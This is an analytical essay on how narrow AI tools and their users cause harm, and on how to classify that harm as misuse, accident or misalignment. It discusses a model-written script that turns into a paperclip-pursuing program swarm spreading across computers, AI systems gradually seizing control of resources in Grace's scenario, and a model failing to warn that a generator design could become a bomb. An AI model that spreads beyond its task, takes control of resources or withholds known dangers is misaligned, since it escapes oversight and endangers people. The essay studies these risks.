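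This user could have kept the plans private, so the harm isn't structural in the strict sense. It becomes more structural as the tool spreads, as with openly released design tools. If thousands of people have GPT-N and want cheap power, someone will publish the plans even if others keep them private.

Another commenter argued that the story describes a "vulnerable world" rather than misalignment. In such a world, a very dangerous technology is so widely available that a few people can do catastrophic damage. On this view, GPT-N gave its user what the user wanted, and misuse could still end the world even if researchers had completely solved AI alignment. The remedies would be the usual limits on access and making the model harder to retrain for dangerous research.

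The commenter is right that GPT-N was aligned with its user, at least as the user understood the request. But these remedies mostly stop people with bad motives, and this user had none. Someone else in the discussion had suggested restricting such a tool to its designers. The reply was that restrictions are necessary, since GPT-N could also give out bomb plans on request. They are not sufficient, because a small, trusted group trying to help the world could ask for a generator and forget to ask about bombs.

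### Levers and dice

Rohin Shah's first reaction was that Wentworth's conclusion was too obvious to mention, since nothing is inherently safe and nobody would give a knife to a baby. As Shah understood it, the case for tool AI had always been more modest. A tool doesn't optimise against people, so it avoids the risks in which an AI system works against its users. On this view, anyone who wants people to worry about tools has to show that the remaining risk is reasonably large.

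Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by accident. A little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. Wentworth blames the plane's design more than the pilots, and he thinks AI tools will have a much worse version of this problem because the systems behind the interface are much more complicated. If an interface makes it easy to ask for something catastrophic without realising it, somebody will make that mistake.

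A commenter objected that the levers caused trouble because they were close together as well as alike. Nobody knows how close ordinary requests to a powerful tool are to disastrous ones. The reply replaced the two levers with a panel of levers, switches and dials. Someone discovers a combination that extends the flaps and writes it down for other pilots. The instructions work, but if another switch is in the wrong position and it is between four and five on a Thursday afternoon, following them also retracts the landing gear. Like those instructions, the generator plans work, so nobody looks for a second effect.

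Wentworth's other answer was that leaving a danger to users creates more chances for error. Designers who deal with the danger themselves risk getting it wrong once. If they leave it to the users, someone risks getting it wrong every time the tool is used, and some of those uses will turn out badly.

Shah said this made much more sense but was still too strong. He suspects accident rates have been falling for centuries, as people have learned how accidents happen and taken more care with dangerous technology. He sees no reason why they couldn't keep falling towards zero. He hopes people will roll the dice less and less often, so that the total number of rolls stays limited.

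The chance of disaster depends heavily on whether risky requests become rarer over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users make 1,000 risky requests in the first year and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster. If that rate continues for 50 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99%. If the number of requests halves each year, the total stays below 2,000 and the chance is about 18%. A designer with a 10% chance of overlooking the danger would do better than users in either case, but a designer's mistake affects everyone at once.

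The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast people learn and whether they get the chance. Pilots and engineers learned about the levers from landings that went wrong. With powerful tools, small failures may also come first and teach people what to look for, and Shah's view seems to depend on this. But if someone published a design for a warhead that could be built in a garage, the first failure could also be the worst. Shah would prefer to leave safety to a system that people know is safe, but thinks it acceptable to rely partly on human care until such a system exists.

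### Harm by omission

GPT-N contributed to the disaster by failing to warn the user that the generator could easily become a bomb. Most people would blame a human engineer who knew this and kept quiet. GPT-N could have produced the warning, but it had no concern for the user and no sense that anything was missing from its answer.

Whether this counts as misalignment for Google DeepMind depends on which of its definitions applies. The short one requires the system to cause harm knowingly, and it isn't clear that GPT-N "knows" a fact just because it would state that fact if asked. The longer definition fits better, because GPT-N didn't mention the danger as a result of being trained to answer the question and stop. That cause is inside the system, and its designers presumably wouldn't endorse it. A narrow generator-design program would have no warning to give, so any blame for the omission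 would fall on the people who chose its score or relied on it without checking.

Text predictors could be more prone to such omissions because of how they learn. A commenter imagined that every easy fusion design could become a bomb, and that 99% of the people who invented one would realise this and say nothing, while the other 1% would publish an article. A predictor learns from what people publish, so it would write like the 1% and have no examples of the other 99%'s caution to copy.

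One proposed remedy is "consent-based helpfulness", in which the system would help only when it was confident that the user wanted something and understood its consequences. In the generator story, it would keep talking with the user until they understood and approved the consequences for society. That would probably have been enough for Wentworth's user, who wanted clean power and would have been horrified by the danger. It protects other people less, because another user might understand the danger and approve of it.

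The same commenter considered an AI agent that works out what its user values and withholds the design because of those values. But such an agent might act on a mistaken estimate of the values, become too sure of the estimate to accept correction, or manipulate the user. It would also not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

### When the best answer is a program

The generator does nothing until a person builds it. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, describes a tool whose answer is a program that acts. The tool is a language model with no wants, plans or memory between queries. Its user needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model provides a short script. Once someone runs it, the script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and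 runs all the code.

The model can produce this script even if it has no desire to act, because training has made it good at finding answers that would work. Suppose each of ten ideas for getting the paperclips has a 20% chance of success. A user who picks one idea succeeds 20% of the time. A program that tries all ten succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, if the ideas succeed or fail independently. The program is therefore the answer most likely to work, and a model that is good enough at answering questions will tend to find it.

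In the story, the user reads the script and sensibly doesn't run it. The essay then describes what might have happened if the user had. The script might have crashed, or placed a pile of unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might have detected that the programs were badly coordinated and written code to fix this, and later copies might have improved that code until a swarm of programs was pursuing paperclips across every computer it could reach. The model at the centre would be no smarter than before. The essay concludes that the danger lies in being extremely good at finding what works, and that an agent "merely actualizes this danger".

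In the paperclip story taken alone, the harm seems to come from the person instead, because the script hurts nobody unless the user runs it. The essay grants that holding back is easier without an agent, but adds that a ban on agents won't protect the user for long. If the user forbids scripts that call the model, the next-best script calls a different model. If the user wants only advice on building a paperclip factory, the model helps to invent self-replicating machines, which somebody could later use to kill everyone.

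The factory example has the same problem as the fusion generator. The person carries out the answer, sees that it works and still doesn't notice the danger. Refusing to run an answer protects well only when a reader can tell that it is dangerous, as a programmer could with the script. When the answer looks fine, the person who runs it can't reasonably be expected to find the danger it already contains.

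The essay goes too far when it predicts that all models will eventually "kill you with agents". Many things would have to go right for a few lines of code to become a self-improving swarm, and the essay doesn't estimate how often they would. The prediction also assumes a tool that can return any kind of output. A rent-setting program can return only rents, so even a very good search won't make it return a program. A tool that returns only molecules can still return a poison. Restricting a tool to one domain therefore protects people much better from accidental agents than from hidden dangers.

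### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants to build a highly capable AI that is deliberately non-agentic. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. An AI system needs all three to pose the danger that worries them, so they would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities. One component proposes theories to explain the data, and another estimates the probability of an answer to a given question.

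Their idea of a goal is quite demanding. A classifier that only fits its observations has no goal, but one that artificially gives one class double weight already has a preference. By that standard, even a rent-setting program arguably has a goal, though it has little knowledge and few capabilities.

The design aims to remove the risk of losing control to a system that has developed hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the formal case for it, which depends on two features. The first concerns the training data. Most text goes in as a record that someone claimed X, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether X is true. It should therefore learn to explain people's goals and lies without copying them. The second is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. (Training a feed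 ranker on long-run engagement breaks exactly this rule.)

They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper sorts all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band do equally well on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. The paper doesn't measure either number, but it argues that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C should be small because nothing in the training favours harm.

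*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, predicts that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agents. Bengio and his co-authors themselves acknowledge the difficulty that a prediction can make itself true. A forecast that a bank will fail might start a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive might prevent one. Either forecast would then be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which to give. The 2026 design leaves the choice to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit. This keeps the goal out of the predictor, but it also lets whoever writes the criteria set the target.

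Neither paper claims to solve misuse. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the design should prevent accidental loss of control but that misuse would need further measures. A user could ask Scientist AI for help with a bioweapon or propaganda. They could also turn it into an agent, even inadvertently, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers, much as the paperclip script does. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system as a guardrail that withholds any answer too likely to cause harm, and say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. The formal argument of 2026 also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

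The predictor alone wouldn't have helped Wentworth's user, because it could answer every question about the generator truthfully without anyone mentioning bombs. The guardrail might have, since it checks for harm whether or not the user thinks to ask, which is the kind of built-in check Wentworth wanted. In the 2026 version, it compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. If releasing the design would raise the odds of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, that would be a tenfold increase, and the guardrail would withhold the design if the limit were lower than that. But it checks only for the harms its designers have specified, so a danger nobody has thought of could still get through. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the data will be good enough to recognise the specified harms.

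### The project in 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero's *Research* now describes the system as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks the generator. The theory is further along than the engineering. For example, the step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety case in July. It describes the safety case as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and mentions experiments that could test those assumptions.

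The project has much more money than it did a year ago. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions it rates as too likely to cause harm.

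## When a person and an optimizer count as one misaligned agent

Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, but the people who use it will have some. In a 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's essay on tools and agents, a commenter compared two systems: a person using a tool to reach some goal efficiently, and an artificial agent reaching the same goal just as efficiently without a person. The commenter agreed that the tool isn't an agent, but saw little reason to prefer the person with the tool. To the commenter, the important question was whether one endorsed the goal.

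Someone replied that the person matters for two reasons. Evolution has already given people a morality, so nobody has to code one. And if almost everyone has the tool, people can use it to keep one another in check. The commenter accepted both points but considered human morality so unreliable that, if nothing better was available, it might be better to build neither system.

Today's narrow tools give the reply little support. The cost predictor's developers presumably had ordinary human morality, but they still had to express their aim as a label, and they picked a bad one. Wide access to RealPage's software didn't protect tenants, since rents were higher where more landlords had adopted it. Two navies with excellent sonar might each be more frightened than if neither had it.

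The original comparison also has a gap, because it assumes that P and T together pursue G as A does. In practice, a person and a tool may act as one agent, or the person may just consult the tool sometimes.

### Latour's gun

In his chapter *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour rejects both the gun-control campaigners' slogan that guns kill people and the National Rifle Association's reply that people kill people. The first implies that holding a gun turns a good citizen into a dangerous one, and the second that the gun only speeds up what its owner was going to do anyway.

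In Latour's account, an angry person who can't get revenge unaided takes a detour by picking up a gun. The person may then carry on with the original goal, as the NRA assumes, or may drift towards what the gun was made for. More often, he thinks, a new goal appears, as when someone who wanted only to injure now wants to kill. "You are a different person with the gun in your hand," he writes. The gun has changed too, from an object in a drawer to a weapon aimed at somebody. For Latour, the person and the gun have become a new actor and share responsibility for what it does.

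The lawsuit over nH Predict makes a similar allegation, that managers aimed to keep stays within 1% of the number of days the program predicted. Insurers always have a reason to want short stays, but nobody could have set this target before a program made the predictions. If the allegation is true, the software gave managers a new goal as well as serving an old one.

Latour's idea is too broad to settle when a person and a tool count as one agent, because it also makes a person with an umbrella a new actor. Sharing responsibility with a gun is also odd, because nobody can persuade, punish or sue one. Four other tests, from philosophy and AI research, are more precise.

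### Who supplies each part of the agency

One way to analyze an agent is to list what it needs: goals, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan, and the means to act. Different people or tools can supply these. For example, a family wants a new kitchen, an architect plans it, and a builder has the tools. Google Maps does the planning for one kind of goal, and the driver supplies the rest.

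| Case | Goal | Understanding of the situation | Planning | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug-design exercise | The two scientists | The scientists | The program, for molecules only | None, since nobody made the molecules |
| Care after a hospital stay, as the plaintiffs allege | The insurer's managers | Mostly the patient's doctors | The program's estimate and the managers' 1% target | The insurer, which can stop paying |
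| Rent-setting with auto-accept | The landlord | Mostly the program, from competitors' leases | The program | The landlord's leasing system |

The insurer and its software together have all four parts, as do the landlord and the landlord's software, so either pair could be an agent by this test. The drug-design pair would need a chemist to qualify.

The test is easy to pass, though, because a landlord with no software already has all four parts. A full row may therefore describe only a landlord with a tool. A stricter test would consider what the person would lose without the program. A landlord who gave up RealPage's software would lose most of its knowledge of what rivals' tenants pay and, if it had used auto-accept, its routine for setting rents. A hospital that gave up the cost predictor would lose a ranking but still have doctors who know the patients.

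The insurer's row has a different weakness. If the allegations are true, the parts were badly connected, because the doctors' knowledge of a patient had little effect on the plan. The insurer and its program would then be an agent that ignored much of the information available to it.

A person who gets plans from outside also has to worry about the planner's own interests, as with a human adviser who has a conflict of interest. A program can plan without wanting anything, but its developer can build a bias into the plans. The government's complaint describes something close to this at RealPage, whose software enforced a minimum rent more strictly than a maximum. A landlord who accepted every recommendation was carrying out some of RealPage's choices as well as its own.

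### What would change if the effects changed

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

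Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If someone changes the game so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left.

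The causal diagram for this game has two rows. The lower row runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to the cheese. The upper row contains the rule that governs each of these: the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and the placement of the cheese. An arrow runs down from each rule to the thing it governs. Two more arrows run from the slipperiness and the placement of the cheese back to the mouse's way of choosing, because the mouse chooses according to what will happen later. These two arrows mark the mouse as an agent, and a diagram of falling dominoes would not have them.

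The same method identifies the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any later effect, so the cheese is the goal.

By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

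Most narrow optimizers, like the thermostat, fail the test on their own. The cost predictor would produce the same scores even if the care programme began to harm its patients. But the hospital would presumably stop enrolling people, and the manufacturer did work on a new label once it learned what effect the scores were having, so the predictor and the people around it pass the test together. The drug-design program also fails alone, since its list would stay the same if one of its "poisons" turned out to be a cure.

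The test can also reveal what a pair pursues by showing which effects lead it to change. Facebook adjusted its 2018 ranking formula quickly when it lost users, but slowly when its researchers found that the formula rewarded anger. This is rough evidence that Facebook and its ranker together pursued usage, and reduced anger when that required little sacrifice. But a slow response is evidence of indifference only once the people responsible know about the effect.

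The number of agents the method finds depends on how detailed the diagram is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning programs, in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" picks the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed diagram, the actor and the critic are separate agents, with the actor optimizing for high predictions and the critic for accurate ones. A coarser diagram contains a single agent that optimizes for reward. Both diagrams are correct, but it is a mistake to draw the detailed one and treat only the critic as an agent, because then nothing in the diagram seems to be optimizing for reward.

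An insurer could work much like this. Suppose its staff want only to match the number of days of care that a program predicts, and developers trained the program only to predict accurately. Neither is trying to shorten anyone's care. But a manager could get shorter stays, for instance by disciplining staff only when a stay runs over the prediction. An investigator who examined the staff and the software separately would miss this.

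The method has two limitations that matter for human-tool pairs. First, it merges a person and a robot into one agent when they share exactly the same goal, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error. Second, the result depends on which quantities the modeller includes. If a diagram of an insurer includes the length of stays but not profit, short stays will look like the goal, but adding profit may show that they are only a means to it.

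### What returns after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, even when something disturbs it on the way. He does not start by looking for an agent within the system.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x of 1 and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the program corrects it step by step and still ends at about 1.414. A team building a house passes the same test, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it. A satellite fails, because a push sends it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return.

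Flint also excludes a network that identifies faces, because it turns an image into an answer in a single pass. The cost predictor presumably fails to qualify for the same reason. A drug-design search can qualify as an optimizer, but only inside the computer. If someone spoils its half-finished molecules, the search returns to high-scoring ones, but if someone throws away the printed list, nothing in the program prints another.

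The alleged 1% target could make the insurer and its software pass the test in the outside world. If the target applies to each employee's average, an employee who allows one patient a longer stay has to shorten other patients' stays, which brings the average back to the prediction. The two pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market also pass, because they returned to the high price after a forced cut. Nobody had told either program to cooperate, so a system can steer reliably towards an outcome that no person chose.

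The tension between nuclear powers over submarines does not seem to make two navies and their software one large agent with war as its goal. If diplomats defuse a crisis, no part of the system works to bring it back, even though another crisis remains possible.

Flint thinks that for many systems it is a mistake to ask which part does the optimizing, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A person can't earn money without a liver, but the liver isn't pursuing money. We can still ask how small a change would redirect the whole system. A robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley might move it to the top if someone flipped a sign in its code. Urbina and Ekins made almost the same change when they added predicted toxicity to the score instead of subtracting it. If changing one sign can redirect a person and an optimizer together, it makes sense to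 guard access to the score more closely than access to the rest of the software.

### Which description predicts better

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is more practical. It is useful to call something an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. For a person and a tool, an observer can compare a prediction that gives the pair a single aim with one that treats the two separately.

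Suppose an insurer's program estimates that a patient will need 20 days of care, and the patient's doctor estimates 30. One observer thinks the insurer's reviewer is a professional who weighs both estimates, and expects care to end after about 25 days. Another thinks the insurer and its program together aim to end care on the predicted day, and expects it to end after 20. Records of a few hundred such disagreements would show which observer was right.

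The dispute about how often landlords accepted RealPage's recommendations matters for the same reason. If they accepted 90%, the program's output was enough to predict most rents. If they accepted far fewer, as RealPage maintains, predicting rents would also require knowing what each landlord thought.

However, good predictions don't prove that a pair has an aim. A driver who always obeys Google Maps is easy to predict, but the two might not share an aim that would persist if the destination changed. Kenton and colleagues make a related criticism of a formal version of Dennett's idea, which measures how much assuming an objective shortens the description of a system's behaviour. Because this measure considers only actual behaviour, it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

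The aim of a person and an optimizer working together is easier to identify when circumstances change. During the six-hour drug-design run, the scientists' behaviour was consistent with wanting new poisons. If that had been their aim, we would expect them to go on to refine the list and look for someone to make the best candidates. Instead, they stopped and wrote a warning, which fits a different aim.

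### Whether it helps to merge them

Whether a person and an optimizer count as one agent matters a good deal in arguments about catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that combine advanced capability with planning and an understanding of how to gain and keep power. Narrow tools have at most the first of these, but a person can supply the other two.

In a standard thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips devises a strategy that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In a revised version, the system is very good at optimizing production but can't plan strategically or understand its situation. A power-hungry person instead breaks the work into steps, makes the difficult decisions, and hides and expands the operation. Everyone else still ends up dead or powerless. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges,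 is a much smaller real example, since its makers supplied all the strategy. If catastrophe needs only a capable tool and a willing person, it could come sooner than if AI systems first had to develop goals.

One objection is that the person and the tool together have everything Carlsmith requires of a dangerous agent, so the revised story has only divided that agent between them. Defenders reply that it matters where the agency is. Laws and access controls can restrain a person, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system won't develop dangerous goals. People who direct a tool have to coordinate with it and with each other, which leaves traces. One person can also direct only a limited number of tools at once.

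The cases in health care, housing and social media support the claims about prevention and detection fairly well. Settlements have changed rent-setting software and will change teenagers' feeds, but legal threats work only because people and companies care about the consequences. Much of the evidence about Facebook's motives comes from internal documents, as does the allegation about naviHealth's 1% target, but a trained model leaves no such record of its aims.

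The claim about scale is weaker. It holds for someone who has to make a new strategic decision at every step, but the person who sets a narrow tool's target may decide only once. One vendor's software can recommend rents for millions of apartments, and one rule about length of stay can cover every patient in a health plan.

It seems sensible to treat the person and the optimizer as one agent when asking what they pursue and whom they harm, but to consider them separately when choosing a remedy. A regulator who inspects only the tool may never find the pair's aim. But if the regulator knows only that the pair is harmful, they can't tell whether to change the score the tool optimizes, retrain the staff or prosecute somebody.

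### Misaligned with whom

Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment compares an AI system with its developer's intentions, but a tool can also be misaligned with its user's. The cost predictor was misaligned with any hospital that wanted to find its sickest patients, because it found the most expensive ones. A human-tool pair already includes the user's aims, so any misalignment has to be with somebody outside the pair.

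One option is to judge misalignment relative to the developer. If a customer reverses the score in a drug-design program to search for poisons, the customer and the program together are misaligned with the company that made it. A government that builds its own program for the same purpose is not misaligned with any developer, though it could be just as dangerous. This comparison is therefore useful mainly to developers, who need to know what to forbid.

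A comparison with society covers both the government's weapons programme and Wentworth's fusion generator, where the user got what he or she asked for but exposed everyone else to the risk of homemade bombs. But society rarely has a single aim. It includes both landlords and tenants, and voters in one country may gladly pay for sonar that terrifies people in another. It is clearer to name the people who lose, such as the Black patients who were passed over because of the cost score.

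Naming the people affected doesn't show that they were wronged. Tenants nearly always want lower rents than landlords do, and that disagreement isn't misalignment in any useful sense. The government objected to rents above what competition would have produced, so its standard came from antitrust law rather than from tenants' wishes. A charge of misalignment needs a standard like this, which might be the coverage an insurer's plan promises or the purpose a hospital announced for its care programme.

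The same person and optimizer can be aligned with one party and misaligned with another. If the rent-setting allegations are true, a landlord and its software were aligned with RealPage, whose design they followed, and misaligned with the tenants. Just calling the software "misaligned" leaves out what people dispute.

### Where the division into person and tool fails

It is hard to name one party that set the cost predictor's target. The manufacturer chose the label, the hospital set the cut-offs, and doctors made some of the final choices. Together they favoured people whose care was likely to be expensive, but nobody seems to have held that whole goal. Asking who could have changed each part is more useful here than asking whose goal it was.

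At other times, a person is nominally the decision-maker but does almost nothing. A manager who approves every recommendation supplies neither the goal nor any judgment, and is part of the means of acting, much like an auto-accept feature. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests a test in which an auditor plants 20 absurd recommendations among 1,000 ordinary ones and counts how many the manager rejects. Catching 18 would show that the manager is a real part of the decision, while catching only one would show that the manager is mostly a formality. The doctors in the cost study were somewhere in between, since they made choices but did little to correct the ranking.

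A feed creates a different problem, because it can change the person who is supposed to judge it. To prevent this, an earlier paper proposed that a recommender should optimize the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of real clicks. Changing a user's opinions would then seem not to improve the recommender's score. Kenton and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that paper, found a gap in the proposal. Developers commonly build such a model from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If those recommendations had changed people differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. On this reading, the recommender is still influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

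This also weakens the 2012 argument that the important question is whether one endorses the goal. Someone who has used a feed for several years may endorse the goal partly because of what the feed has shown them. They might have answered differently before they started using it, and it isn't obvious which answer should count.

The division can also fail when several parties with different interests set a tool's targets. A landlord using RealPage's software wanted income from its own buildings, while RealPage presumably wanted landlords to keep paying for the software. Kenton and colleagues' method can overlook a party in RealPage's position. They describe a diagram in which the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's payoff, and the first agent's payoff depends on what the second does. Because there is no direct route from the first agent's choice to its own payoff, the method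 wrongly treats that choice as a matter of chance. Similarly, RealPage's rent recommendation affects the landlord's income, and the landlord's decision to renew affects RealPage's. An analyst who relied on the method might therefore conclude that the landlord was the only agent, even though the Justice Department sued RealPage first.

### Bob's bargain

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that anyone can always trace a disaster to one party's values. She starts from a common way of sorting AI disasters by who wanted the outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it, and in an accident nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error.

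Grace's example is Bob, who is deciding whether to get an AI system that plans strategy for his business. The business will thrive if he gets it, and he will struggle otherwise. He suspects that if people keep adopting such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years. Grace expects him to get it without hesitation, just as businesses use petrol vehicles even when the people involved expect a climate catastrophe. In her scenario, the AI systems gradually acquire resources and influence. Their actual goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually put all the resources in the universe into many thriving 21st-century companies.

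The outcome looks like misalignment because the strange values belong to the AI systems. But it also looks like misuse, since it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it. For the legislators or the makers of the technology, leaving the decision to Bob may have been an accident. Grace concludes that the disaster needed both a user like Bob and a misaligned AI, and she considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

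Bob and his software are poorly described as a single agent. They have different goals, and each goal is met at the expense of people outside the deal, so "bargain" is a better word than "pair". Calling Bob a misuser is also a little harsh by Grace's own definition, because he accepts the worthless future but doesn't want it. On the legal scale from accident to intent, that is closer to recklessness or oblique intent. There is also a structural cause, because if Bob refused, a competitor would presumably buy the system.

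A narrow optimizer couldn't make this bargain because it doesn't want anything, but its vendor could take the AI's place in it. If the government's account of RealPage is right, landlords got higher rents and the vendor got more customers, both at the expense of tenants who had no say.

### When the target-setter is an AI system

AI systems can now do much of what the person in a human-tool pair used to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests gave evidence that the designs bound to five targets. The general-purpose models did part of the search themselves and relied on narrow, specialised models to help supply sequences and choose candidates.

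Who decided what is clearer in an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that two of the company's Claude models tried to design small new proteins that would bind to each of 16 target proteins. In runs of 24 to 48 hours, the models researched the targets, chose where on each one the new proteins should bind, ran open-source design programs and ranked the results. No person contributed to any design decision. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. One target gave no usable measurements. For the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and 14 of the targets had at least one successful design.

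People still set much of the target. They chose the 16 proteins and wrote about 16,000 words of instructions, which specified the score for ranking designs. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes the high success rate mainly to this score. The score used a new narrow model that seems to judge designs better than its competitors, and Claude had instructions to use it. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, also gives the specialist models much of the credit. He thinks the innovation was to coordinate them through ordinary language, which non-experts in protein design can now do.

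Claude supplied most of the planning and situational understanding, while people kept the overall goal. Claude also comes closer than the design programs to passing the test of changed effects. The programs it ran had no way to check their own scores, but Claude tested whether the ranking score identified molecules already known to bind to each protein, which gave it a chance to notice if the score didn't work for that protein.

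This arrangement further weakens the claim that human attention limits how many tools one person can direct. One operator prepared each run, and two of the runs handled 14 proteins at once. During a run, people sent only short instructions to resume after a technical failure.

An AI agent could make detection easier or harder. Claude kept a complete record of its decisions, which few managers do. But the agent's own record would be weak evidence if an investigator suspected the agent itself. Developers would also need to rethink access controls, because a check of users' credentials may approve a trustworthy person whose AI agent then decides what to request from the tool.

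Narrow tools could also make a badly motivated AI agent more dangerous. Such an agent wouldn't have to be good at forecasting or protein design itself if it could use programs that were. On this argument, a tool that matches a human expert helps people only modestly, since they already have experts, but may help the agent a great deal. The argument is now somewhat weaker for planning and forecasting, which general-purpose agents increasingly do themselves. It remains stronger for specialised work, where even Claude's results depended on borrowed models.

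In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, people chose the target proteins. If an AI agent chose them, it might know the likely effects of its choice. Google DeepMind's short definition of misalignment excludes narrow optimizers because they can't knowingly cause harm, but it could then apply to the agent using them.

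## How the six cases sort, and how other schemes would sort them

In all six cases, every intention belonged to a person or an organisation, though an AI agent that chose its own targets might have intentions of its own to classify. The two health-care predictors have separate rows in the table because they differ in most of the columns. The rows on nH Predict and rent-setting assume the allegations are true. The first row, on the drug-design exercise, assumes a hostile user because the scientists who ran the exercise harmed nobody.

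| Case | Did the tool do what its makers built it to do? | What the target-setter intended | What they foresaw | Could one party have prevented the harm by acting differently? | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design model with a reversed score | Yes | Poison | The harm | Yes, the user | Misuse |
| Cost predictor | Yes | To find patients for extra care and save money | Not the racial gap, though they could have | Yes, the manufacturer | Accident, in the safety engineer's broad sense |
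| nH Predict | Apparently | Shorter stays, to save money | That patients won most appeals | Yes, the insurer | None |
| Submarine tracking | Yes | Mostly defence | Often, the rival's alarm | No, except perhaps the US Navy | Structural |
| Rent-setting software | Yes | Rents above the competitive level | The same | Yes, RealPage | Misuse by a group |
| Facebook's feed ranking | Yes | More interaction and engagement | Little at launch, the anger by 2019 | Yes, Facebook | Accident at launch, none afterwards |
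| Fusion generator | Yes | Cheap, clean power | No harm | Yes, the user | None |

No tool in the table clearly malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined accidents by whether the system behaved in an unintended way, so their definition doesn't separate these six cases. This is partly due to the choice of cases. If a toxicity model classified a dangerous drug as safe, a narrow tool would have malfunctioned, and the result would be an ordinary accident.

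Intent decides the label for drug design and rent-setting, and whether one party could have prevented the harm decides it for submarine tracking. In the other four rows, nobody wanted the harm for its own sake and one party could have prevented it. Those four differ mainly in foresight. The foresight column therefore sorts most of the rows, but none of the three definitions mentions foresight.

This leaves no good label for a harm that someone expected but didn't seek, as with Facebook after the warnings and, if the plaintiffs are right, nH Predict's managers. The fusion generator lacks a label for a different reason. Its user foresaw no harm, and the people who do the damage may never touch the AI.

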